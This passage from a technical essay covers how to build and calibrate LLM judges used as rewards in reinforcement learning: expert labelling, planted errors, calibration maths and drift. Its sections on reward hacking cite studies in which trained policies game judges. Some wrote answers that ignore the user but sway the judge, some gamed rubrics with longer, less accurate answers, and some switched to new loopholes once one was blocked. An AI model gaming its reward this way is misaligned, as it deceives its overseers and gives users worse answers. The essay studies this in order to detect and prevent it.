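Wang and colleagues defend labelling by qualified people under controls. They required a relevant degree for scientific questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. Three to five people labelled each comparison and gave a short written reason. They could search the internet but not use language models. Cheaper labour can be worse than a model. Li, Wu and colleagues found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* that LLM judges did better overall than crowdworkers at spotting poor texts, although the task was difficult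 for both. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adds that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the labellers' biases and inconsistencies.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how useful a few hundred expert labels can be in a field where even experts have no answer key. Its judge reads an argument, for instance about decision theory or AI safety, and rates a critique of it. The data come from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which contains 951 critiques with expert ratings. The ratings cover how central the attacked point is, how strong the attack is, whether the critique's claims are correct, how clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant, and whether it keeps to one issue. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used a version with 763 critiques, one reference rater gave all the ratings, including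 one for overall quality. That paper calls its critiques human-written, but *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports separate results for human-written and model-written critiques.

The project fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to output a single digit from 0 to 9. As with Liu and colleagues' judges, its score is the probability-weighted average of the digits. The training target was a bell curve over the digits, centred on the expert's rating, so the penalty grew with distance from that rating. This target also stops the model from reaching an average of 0.5 by splitting its probability between 0 and 1.

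The project trained a judge on each of five splits of the data and tested it on the critiques held out of that split. The ranking error fell on all five, and on average training closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The training was too short. On one split, three passes through 343 critiques lowered the error from 0.111 to 0.076, while twelve passes through 262 of them lowered it to 0.053.

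Most of the improvement came from the worst critiques. The table covers the critiques in one test split that the expert rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Author of the poor critique | Number | Mean score before training | Scored 0.9 or higher before training | Scored 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

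These critiques are among the worst, but the untrained judge scored many of them near the top of its scale, which is the harmful kind of error in training. Labels on poor responses can therefore make a judge's highest scores more accurate. They don't teach it to tell an excellent critique from a good one, and the project gives no separate results for the critiques that the expert rated highest. A team would need expert ratings of many excellent critiques, preferably several of the same argument, to check whether the judge ranks the best ones correctly.

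The true failure rate could still be about 3%, because the 0% result comes from only 100 poor critiques. The project team has not yet trained a policy with the judge and expects reward hacking to be a major difficulty.

The higher rate for model-written critiques may come from the judge responding to fluent, confident prose. It may also come from how the dataset was built. Judge models screened the model-written critiques before they entered it, so a poor critique that passed was more likely to be one that judges overrate. This screening would exaggerate the difference between human and model authors.

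### The rewrite test

The project used rewrites to check whether its judge had learned about arguments or only about wording. The test has three steps.

1. Rewrite each held-out response in different words without changing its content.
2. Score the originals and the rewrites with the judge, before and after tuning.
3. Measure the ranking error on the rewrites, and how far each response's score moves when only the wording changes.

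The judge's improvement remained on the rewrites, so tuning had taught it more than to recognise phrases from the training critiques. Rewriting also barely changed individual scores, either before or after training.

This second result makes the first harder to interpret. Wording had almost no effect on the untrained judge, yet the judge overrated model-written junk more often than human-written junk. The cause must be something that survives rewriting, such as an orderly structure or a plausible but irrelevant point. If a language model did the rewriting, the rewritten text may also have kept a model's style. The project notes that surface cues could survive in this way.

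A sharper version of the test would have a model rewrite only the poor critiques that people wrote. The untrained judge scored 10% of the originals at 0.9 or higher. If that share rose towards 29% after rewriting, the judge would be responding to the model's style. If it stayed at 10%, the difference would have to come from content or from the earlier screening. With only 42 such critiques, the comparison would be rough, but it would need no new expert ratings as long as the rewrites preserved the content.

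The project also translated the critiques into Mandarin, which changes every word. On two of the five splits, the trained judge did worse on the translations than the untrained one. Longer training seems to help here too. On the split with twelve passes, the error on Mandarin fell from 0.098 to 0.055, close to the error on English.

### Letting people set the topics and models write

*TASTE*, an Anthropic study by Baig, Joren and Benton, divides the work differently. It tests whether models can tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer, using comparisons built in five steps.

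1. They collected 93 proposals that people had presented in Anthropic's fellowship programme.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and worked backwards to questions that might have led to it. The team discarded questions that were vague or gave away the idea, wrote some of its own, and ended with 45.
3. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals, three for each question.
4. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
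5. The team kept pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident of both scores and the scores differed by at least two points. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

Other researchers' preferences, estimated from their scores, matched the labels on the 92 resulting pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance.

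Here the people's own proposals shape only the questions, and one model writes all the answers. This keeps the topics realistic and prevents a judge from doing well by telling human writing from machine writing. The set is also easy to extend, since the same questions can be given to a newer model or to the policy.

The labels still take a lot of time. For every five questions, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring alone and 60 minutes in discussion. Four researchers scored each of the 45 questions, which took 90 hours in total, or ten minutes for each of the 540 scores. The strict selection left only 92 pairs, so each finished pair took about an hour, as long as one of Krumdick and colleagues' expert-written questions and answers.

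The selection is also too coarse for calibrating a reward judge. The two-point gap removes close calls, including those between two strong proposals, where a reward judge has to be accurate during training. Most pairs compare proposals for different questions, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question. Only 18 pairs shared a question, and on those the models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered it, against the rubric's instructions. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs. *TASTE* is a benchmark, so Baig and colleagues had good reason to prefer labels that other researchers would confirm. A team calibrating a reward judge could use the same process but keep more of the close pairs.

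Baig and colleagues also put labelled examples in the judge's prompt, which helped only some models. The models' written justifications show that they relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to like. A judge can therefore pick up the labellers' habits even from good expert labels.

In other hybrids, the expert revises a model's draft, as with Shi and colleagues' references, or corrects a judge's verdict. Correcting verdicts is risky. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes experiments in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Tuning the judge on those corrections then trains it on its own mistakes, which the expert has approved. Physicians should therefore grade an answer before they see the judge's score.

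### Generated and curated sets compared

The table separates sets that experts write or choose from sets in which models write and experts label, because they have almost opposite weaknesses.

| | A stronger model writes and labels | People write or choose | Models write, experts label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach into the upper tail | As far as the stronger model can write | Includes answers that no model writes, if the experts can write them | As far as the generators can write |
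| Similarity to the policy's responses | Moderate, since length and layout differ | Low | High if the policy is one of the generators |
| Shortcut risk | High if one model supplies most of the good answers | High if people supply most of the good answers, or if popularity depends on length or timing | Lower if every generator supplies both good and bad answers |
| Label validity | Limited by the labeller's knowledge and self-preference | High for checked facts, uncertain for votes | High for checked facts, less certain for matters of taste |
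| Cost | About 40 dollars for 60,000 references in Shi and colleagues' study | About an hour per question and answer in Krumdick and colleagues' study, little for existing votes | About ten minutes per score in Baig and colleagues' study |
| Ease of renewal | Automatic | Slow, unless people keep adding new material | New responses are automatic, new labels need experts |

One argument for generated sets is that they can cover more prompts. A judge used in training has to rank several strong answers to each of thousands of different prompts, and the answers keep changing as the policy learns. Experts can't write examples fast enough to keep up, and even a perfect set of 300 answers is little help with a prompt unlike any in it. Zhang and colleagues improved their policies by having a model compare strong answers, without any human labels. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that references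 don't have to come from a top model. The Qwen 2.5 7B judge was 73.1% accurate with references from the weak model Tulu 2 7B, 73.5% with references from GPT-4o, and 71.0% with none.

Hand curation can reveal a mistake that every model makes, which more generated data can't. If the generator, the labeller and the judge all treat two drugs as safe together when they aren't, the judge will match the labels even on a set of a million answers. The drop in kappa to 0.16 shows how badly a judge can do when it checks an answer against its own wrong answer. The untrained conceptual judge gave almost full marks to nearly a third of one group of worthless critiques, and only the expert's ratings exposed this.

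These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because coverage depends mainly on who writes the responses, while shared mistakes depend mainly on who labels them. That favours the third column as the default, with models, including the policy, writing the responses and experts labelling them. Experts should write answers only where every available generator fails, as with the drug interaction. Where models already write better answers than experts do, experts may have little left to write but may still be able to spot a serious error.

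### The experiment that would decide it

None of these studies trains policies with judges that differ only in whether people or models supplied the calibration set. Zhang and colleagues compared training pairs from the policy with pairs from a stronger model, but GPT-4.1 labelled both. For reference answers, Shi and colleagues made the closest comparison. They first fine-tuned a policy, Llama 3 8B, on reference answers. The policy then wrote five new answers to each instruction and judged them itself, with or without seeing the reference. They then trained it to prefer the best of the five to the worst using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs without a reward score. The table shows the results on two benchmarks, both of which use an LLM judge.

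| Source of the references | Benchmark | Judge without references | Judge with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | AlpacaEval | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Arena-Hard | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AlpacaEval | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Arena-Hard | 41.7 | 58.3 |

References in the judge's prompt improved the policy in all four cases. The lower scores with GPT-4o-mini are hard to interpret, because the policy had also learned to imitate that model's answers in the first stage. The experiment didn't include human-written references, so it supports using references but doesn't show who should write them.

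A decisive test would vary the response source and the label source separately. The medical team could take 60 questions and collect five answers to each from a stronger model and five from physicians, with a similar range of quality in both groups. Physicians and a stronger model would each label all 600 answers independently. This gives four calibration sets of 300:

- model responses with model labels
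- model responses with physician labels
- physician responses with model labels
- physician responses with physician labels

The team would tune the same judge on each set by the same procedure, then use each tuned judge to train the same starting policy with GRPO. Each condition needs several runs because two runs with the same judge can end differently. Reward over-optimisation may appear late, so the team would save policies at several KL distances from the starting policy and compare them at each distance.

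Physicians who took no part in the labelling would then compare the policies' answers without knowing which judge had trained each policy. If one policy's answers are better 55% of the time, about 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes each, the comparisons would take 130 hours for a single pair of policies. An LLM judge would be much cheaper, but it might make the same errors that the experiment is meant to expose.

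If physician labels produced better policies regardless of who wrote the responses, the team should spend its physicians' time on labelling. If physician-written responses helped even with model labels, it would be worth paying physicians to write them. Because model labels are so cheap, the team should also run a fifth condition with a fully generated set that costs as much as the physicians' set. If the policy from this larger set matched the one from the physician-labelled set, the only remaining reason for handwork would be to catch errors that models share, and the team could look for those with far fewer labels.

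## Does the set also need weak and deceptive responses?

The set also needs weak and deceptive responses, because excellent ones can only show how often the judge underrates good answers. Training makes the bad answers that the judge overrates more common, so the set needs to measure overrating too.

A team that leaves bad answers out of the set can't use it to correct the judge's pass rate, because the correction formula needs the judge's specificity, which can be estimated only from unacceptable answers. Suppose the medical judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and passes 60% of the policy's answers. If its specificity is 1, then 67% of the answers are truly acceptable. At a specificity of 0.7 the figure is 50%, at 0.5 it is 25%, and at 0.4 it is zero. With only good answers in the set, the team can't tell which of these figures is right. A single specificity may not be enough, because a judge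 can catch one kind of bad answer and miss another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* therefore lets a judge's error rates differ between regions of the output space.

### Weak answers, near misses and deceptive answers

An ordinary weak answer has flaws that most readers would notice. It might tell the man with chest tightness to exercise more and never mention his heart. A near miss is an excellent answer with one serious error. It might give the correct diagnosis and explain it clearly, then advise him to wait a month before seeing a doctor. A deceptive answer looks excellent to the judge but not to a competent reader. It might cite guidelines that don't exist. An answer can be deceptive in this sense without any intent to deceive, because training favours whatever scores well.

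Ordinary weak answers belong in the set because the policy produces many of them early in training, and judges sometimes overrate even these, as the untrained conceptual judge did.

Near misses matter more later in training, when most answers to a question are sound. If a near miss scores highest in its group, the policy learns the error along with the answer's strengths.

Deceptive answers show where the judge can be exploited. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that judges often confuse polish with substance. It also warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to clinical text with errors that GPT models systematically miss.

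### Near misses under a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions with rubric rewards. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked the answers against the rubric criteria in some runs, and a stronger one, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, did so in others. A panel of three leading models checked the same answers against the same criteria but did not influence training.

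On answers from the starting model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria. It wrongly credited 10.3% of them and wrongly refused credit for 6.8%. These are percentages of all the criteria, so it credited more than 10.3% of the criteria that the answers failed to meet.

Training made this much worse with the weak judge. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. On the medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge.

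A language model then sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited cases by what had gone wrong. In 36%, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, it treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left it out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the precise claim. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, so they are a useful guide to which near misses to collect. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to list the warning signs of a heart attack and say when to call an ambulance, the set should include an otherwise excellent answer that lists the signs but doesn't say when to call.

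A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the starting model's. On a seven-point scale, they scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

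One likely reason is that most rubric criteria reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and few penalise errors or unwanted content.

| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards the presence of content | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Penalises errors or unwanted content | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

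Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, because they didn't change the balance of the rubrics and train again. They also ran each setting only once, and all their measures of quality come from language models. But the explanation is plausible, and a team can check its own rubric for the same weakness by adding three false claims to a long answer that meets every criterion. If the score doesn't drop, the rubric needs a new criterion, and recalibrating the scores won't help. Excellent answers won't reveal this weakness, because they contain what the rubric asks for and little that it ought to penalise.

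### When only the judge is impressed

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen3 judges on off-policy responses labeled by gpt-oss-120b, their gold judge. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on similar responses (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) and how the gold judge rated the policies trained with that judge.

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement | Policies according to the gold judge |
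|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Over-optimised |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Over-optimised |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Over-optimised |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High scores |

The gold judge came to give low ratings to policies trained with the highest-agreement judge, but gave high ratings to those trained with the lowest-agreement judge. Agreement on ordinary responses was therefore a poor predictor of what would happen once a policy had adapted to the judge.

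The high scores were misleading too. The team read more than 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and found the same strategy throughout. The answers didn't do what the user asked, but they contained text that led the judge to rate them highly. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, the policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

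Responses like these need human labels, because the gold judge would have labelled them excellent.

### Checking a judge before, during and after training

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety judge in stages. Jev is a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On harmful prompts, the main reward was one minus this probability.

The team first used 100 labelled responses to set the judge's confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of its confident verdicts were correct. Jev therefore confidently passes a response when it estimates the probability of harm at 7% or less.

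They then checked Jev's verdicts on 1,609 responses that people had labelled. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses and confidently flagged none of the 1,342 harmless ones, so a set of only harmless responses would have shown none of its confident errors.

During training, another model, Qwen3Guard, estimated how often Jev confidently passed harmful responses. In the main run with a Llama policy, these responses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts. But they rose from 14% to 18% of all harmful responses, because training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. Their share of responses to harmful prompts fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, although the fall was statistically significant in only seven.

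When the team rounded the probability to a yes-or-no reward, confidently passed harm rose in both runs, from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. The judge was the same and had the same 30 misses on the labelled responses, so those labels alone couldn't have predicted the difference.

The last stage was a human audit of 200 responses from the final 50 steps of two runs. It included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. According to the final human label, only eight of these (13.3%) were harmful. A team that relied on Qwen3Guard to add all 60 to its calibration set as harmful would have mislabelled 52.

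Across the whole audit, people labelled ten of the confidently passed responses as harmful. GPT-4o-mini, which the team used as a second judge for uncertain cases, caught none of the ten, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. This suggests that many judges share a blind spot. However, the two annotators often disagreed (kappa 0.21), and they did not both call any of the ten harmful. The ten may therefore be borderline cases, and treating them as settled examples of harm would be risky.

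### Making bad responses

Small models and early checkpoints produce plenty of ordinary weak answers. Near misses and deceptive answers are harder to find, so teams often create them deliberately.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate weak responses. A language model changes an instruction slightly, for example from a question about an adult's dose to one about a child's, and then answers the changed version well. The answer is fluent and detailed but wrong for the original question, so the team can label it as the worse of two answers without human annotators.

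The team built such pairs from about 20,000 instructions. They had Llama 3 70B judge each pair up to 15 times, then fine-tuned it on the verdicts that matched the intended label. They repeated this for five rounds.

| Benchmark | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4% | 88.3% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.9% | 84.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| MT-Bench | 77.8% | 78.9% |

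The gains were much smaller on HelpSteer2 and MT-Bench, which measure agreement with human preferences. GPT-4 reached only 79.1% on MT-Bench, so there may have been little room for improvement. Still, a judge trained to detect answers to the wrong question may not detect factual errors in answers to the right one. The automatic labels also fail when the changed instruction is so similar to the original that the same answer suits both.

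Planting an error in a finished answer gives more control. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a procedure for medical answers in which GPT-5.6 Luna checks that each planted error is of the intended type, fits grammatically into the answer, and is serious enough to plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians also review the results. The check for seriousness matters most for a calibration set, because a judge shouldn't take many points off an excellent answer for a trivial slip.

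Each planted error needs a harmless edit to go with it, or a judge could pass the test by penalising any sign of editing. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses both kinds of edit. A reliable judge should change its verdict when an edit makes the answer wrong, and keep it when an edit only changes the formatting or wording.

Small models are less suitable for this work. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral 7B wrote one response to satisfy a rubric item and another to violate it, and Qwen 2.5 7B judged each separately. Across 493 pairs, the verdict changed in the intended direction in 37.7%, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and stayed the same in 44.5%. Random guessing would give 25%, 25% and 50%. The researchers had inspected the pairs by hand, so the judge was probably the main problem, but some of the violations may have been unclear.

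Editing an error into an answer can leave contradictions. If someone changes a dose in one sentence, the next may still explain the original dose, and a judge can catch the mismatch without knowing the right dose. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) avoids this by giving the generator source passages altered to contain a false fact. A language model checks whether the generator's answer adopted the false fact, and the judges see only the original passages. The resulting answer is more likely to be consistent with its error, as a misinformed model's answer would be. The method suits tasks in which the policy works from supplied documents.

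### Harvesting failures

Planted errors reflect what their makers expect to go wrong, but a policy in training may find something nobody expected. A failed training run is therefore valuable, because experts can pick out overrated responses from its late checkpoints. A team can also train a model to look for such responses. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) calls this model the Hacker, and one of the methods it tests retrains the reward model on the Hacker's output before training a new policy.

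Some evidence suggests that this kind of retraining helps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared policies trained with ordinary reward models to policies trained with adversarially trained ones. The latter tended to stay closer to the starting model, and an LLM judge preferred their answers. But Liu and colleagues' policy also did well with an LLM judge, so human comparisons would be more convincing.

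Adding known exploits to the judge's instructions may not be enough. Liu and colleagues saw adversarial outputs in their preliminary runs and wrote rules against them into the judge's prompt, but the policy found a strategy that worked anyway. The team then added rules aimed at that strategy, and the gold judge still failed to detect it. Harvested responses are useful even so, because they let a team find out in minutes that a new rule doesn't work. Some should be kept out of the tuning data for this test.

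### Which bad responses will the policy write?

A flaw in the judge does no harm if the policy never produces a response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy on mathematics problems with judges that compared its answers with a reference. They followed 14 types of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, and calculated an exposure for each:

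exposure = responses per step × share of responses of this type × share of these that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a type that makes up 2% of responses and that the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of 2.6. A type that makes up 0.5% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2.

In 12 of the main runs, the policy came to exploit at least one type. The first type it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A team that tests only what the judge accepts can therefore focus on the wrong flaw. The team also needs to sample the policy's responses to see which bad answers it writes.

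The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On such problems, a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, which gives it a large advantage. The calibration set should therefore include bad answers to hard problems.

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one type of answer with a rule, and each time the policy exploited another type instead. In six runs, the policy exploited a second type after the first, and the judge always accepted the second type more often than the first. So a type that the policy rarely writes can become important later if the judge nearly always accepts it.

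These experiments were somewhat artificial. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy belonged to any of the 14 types, so the researchers fine-tuned the policy to produce them before training began. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The study therefore shows how to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first when several are already present, but not which new ones it will discover. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. This suggests that the policies found their strategy late, so sampling the starting policy would probably have missed it.

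Sampling the starting policy is more useful for creating near misses. The medical team can have physicians mark the errors in a few hundred of the policy's answers, then plant the most common serious errors in excellent answers. If the policy often gives the right drug at the wrong dose, wrong doses make more realistic near misses than invented diseases.

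## Does a calibration hold for other models and as the policy improves?

A team labels its calibration set before training, but the judge keeps grading as the policy changes. Late in a run, the policy gets more answers right, makes different mistakes and may write in a different style. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) lists changes in response style and in the share of correct answers as open problems for judge calibration. The available experiments suggest that a judge's ranking of answers mostly holds up under these changes, usually with a loss of a few points. Its probabilities can become very inaccurate, especially when the share of correct answers changes.

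### Judges that grade stronger models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from one generation of models and tested them on answers from the next. Their weak generators solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and their strong ones solved 42% to 50%. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising which model wrote an answer. They trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, by three methods, which gave nine combinations of judge and method. Each training set had 70,000 pairs, from either the weak generators or the strong ones.

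The table averages the results on new questions. A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Judge | Accuracy on weak models' answers | Accuracy on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on weak models' answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on strong models' answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

In all nine combinations, the judges trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. But the untrained judges lost almost as much on average, 3.5 points compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Training on weak answers therefore neither caused nor removed the drop. A likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

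Training on strong answers removed it. Judges trained on strong answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on strong answers than judges trained on weak ones. The gain was at most 2 points with supervised fine-tuning, and at least 4 with the two methods that also used examples of wrong verdicts. Each accuracy comes from 2,500 pairs and has a standard error of about one point, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

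The loss is smaller when a judge trained on stronger models' answers grades those of weaker models. On weak answers, the judges trained on strong ones were only 1.1 points worse on average than those trained on weak ones, and they were better in three of the nine combinations. Singh and colleagues found smaller effects on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, where judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points when moved to strong answers and gained 1.3 to 4.4 from retraining.

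The judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on answers from new authors. Singh and colleagues also tested them on new answers to mathematics questions from the judges' training data. Accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 2.1 to 10.2 points. Untrained judges' scores on the two sets of questions differed by no more than two points, so the unseen questions weren't much harder, and the trained judges had learned something specific to the questions in their training data.

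This matters less in reinforcement learning than in general evaluation, because the team knows the training prompts in advance and can label answers to them. But the team can rarely label answers to all of them, so it should measure the judge separately on prompts not used for tuning.

Updating an old judge takes less compute than retraining it from the start. Singh and colleagues took judges trained for three passes on the weak answers and trained them for one more pass on strong answers. The table shows accuracy on strong answers for direct preference optimisation, the only method they tested this way.

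| Judge | Weak answers only | Weak, then strong | Strong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The judges updated by continued training gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points in accuracy over the old ones and remained about four points behind those retrained from scratch. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that continued training removes most of the advantage of retraining. The comparison isn't quite fair to the updated judges, because they made only one pass through the strong answers while the retrained judges made three. The updated judges were also trained with a strong penalty for moving away from their old verdicts. Weakening the penalty helped Llama slightly but made the other two worse than before the update.

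### A frozen map during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor's results are more encouraging. Their judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They fitted its Platt curve on answers by Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, then kept the curve fixed while training a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the policy for 100 steps.

For comparison, they built an ordinary softmax judge from the same 27-billion-parameter language model as their own judge. The softmax judge uses the probability that the model gives to each answer option as its next word. They gave it the same prompt and fitted its Platt scaling separately on the same 1,024 labels.

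| On 25,600 answers by the policy | Their judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average probability minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The judge was slightly too cautious, by about the same amount throughout training. The calibration therefore held for a new model and as training changed that model.

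These changes were modest. The policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, whereas Singh and colleagues' strong generators solved about twice as many problems as their weak ones. The judge was also about 15 times as large as the policy. Liu and colleagues' much longer runs suggest that 100 steps may be too few to expose a weakness in the judge.

Other reasons for caution are that Agnihotri and Kapoor built the judge they tested and ran each training condition only once. They could check every answer because mathematics has an answer key, but there is no equivalent for medical advice or essays, where a team would need an LLM judge most.

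The calibration failed when training used only hard problems. These were 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. On the policy's answers to them, the judge's average probability of correctness was 0.28, but only 17% were correct. The judge was still good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.89.

### How a changed success rate breaks the probabilities

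Bayes' rule explains how probabilities can fail while the ranking survives. Suppose the medical judge gives only the scores 9, 7 and 5. Among acceptable answers, 60% get a 9, 30% a 7 and 10% a 5. Among unacceptable answers the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. A 9 is therefore six times as common among acceptable answers as among unacceptable ones, and it multiplies the odds that an answer is acceptable by six:

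odds after seeing the score = odds before × (share of acceptable answers with that score / share of unacceptable answers with that score)

Before we see an answer's score, the odds that it is acceptable depend on the base rate, the share of all answers that are acceptable. The table shows the chance that an answer is acceptable given each score.

| Score | Base rate 20% | Base rate 50% | Base rate 80% |
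|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| 7 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 4% | 14% | 40% |

If the team fits its map on a set with a base rate of 50%, the map converts a score of 9 to an 86% probability that the answer is acceptable. On hard questions with a base rate of 20%, only 60% of answers scoring 9 are acceptable. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.19, but the AUROC is 0.825 at every base rate because it does not depend on how many acceptable and unacceptable answers there are.

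Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the base rate either, so the correction formula of Lee and colleagues still works when the base rate differs between the calibration set and the policy's answers, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both.

A pure change of base rate is easy to correct. In the Platt curve it changes only the intercept:

new intercept = old intercept + log(new odds / old odds)

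In Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibration set, 36% of the answers were correct (odds of 0.56), compared with 17% on the hard problems (odds of 0.20). The formula would lower the intercept by 1.01, from −0.56 to −1.57. An answer to which the judge originally gave a probability of 0.5 would then get a calibrated probability of 0.17 instead of 0.36.

The lower base rate could account for all of the overconfidence on hard problems. If correct answers in the calibration set received an average probability of 0.65, incorrect ones must have averaged about 0.20 to give the overall average of 0.36. With the same two averages on the hard problems, where only 17% of answers are correct, the overall average would be 0.27, close to the observed 0.28. The 0.65 is an assumption, but any value from 0.6 to 0.7 gives a result between 0.26 and 0.29.

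The judge was too cautious on the full set of problems, where the policy probably succeeded much more than 36% of the time. Bayes' rule also predicts this caution, but the error was smaller than the change in base rate alone would suggest. One reason may be that the judge distinguished correct from incorrect answers better on the full set than on the calibration set, where its AUROC was 0.877.

Such errors affect GRPO less than they affect a report of the policy's accuracy, because a wrong intercept keeps the answers to a prompt in the same order. It does change the spacing between their rewards. In the medical example, at a base rate of 20%, the map puts a 7 above a 5 by 0.36, when the true difference is 0.16. A wrong intercept matters more if the team turns probabilities into pass-or-fail rewards. On the hard problems, a threshold of 0.5 would have passed only 65% of the correct answers.

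A single map from judge scores to probabilities also can't be right for both easy and hard prompts if their success rates differ and the scores don't fully reflect the difference. A team that needs probabilities can fit a separate intercept for each difficulty band.

### When a high score means less

If only the base rate changes, a score of 9 still multiplies the odds by six. Other changes alter that multiplier, and adjusting the intercept cannot correct for them.

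Agnihotri and Kapoor tested their judge on answers from the same four models in five subjects. The table shows how often answers were correct when the judge gave them a probability above 0.9 before the Platt fit. The last column comes from applying Bayes' rule to these figures.

| Subject | All answers correct | Correct among those above 0.9 | Multiplier of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 87% | 12 |
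| General knowledge | 48% | 94% | 17 |
| Following instructions | 50% | 91% | 10 |
| Graduate-level science | 39% | 76% | 5 |
| Code | 60% | 74% | 1.9 |

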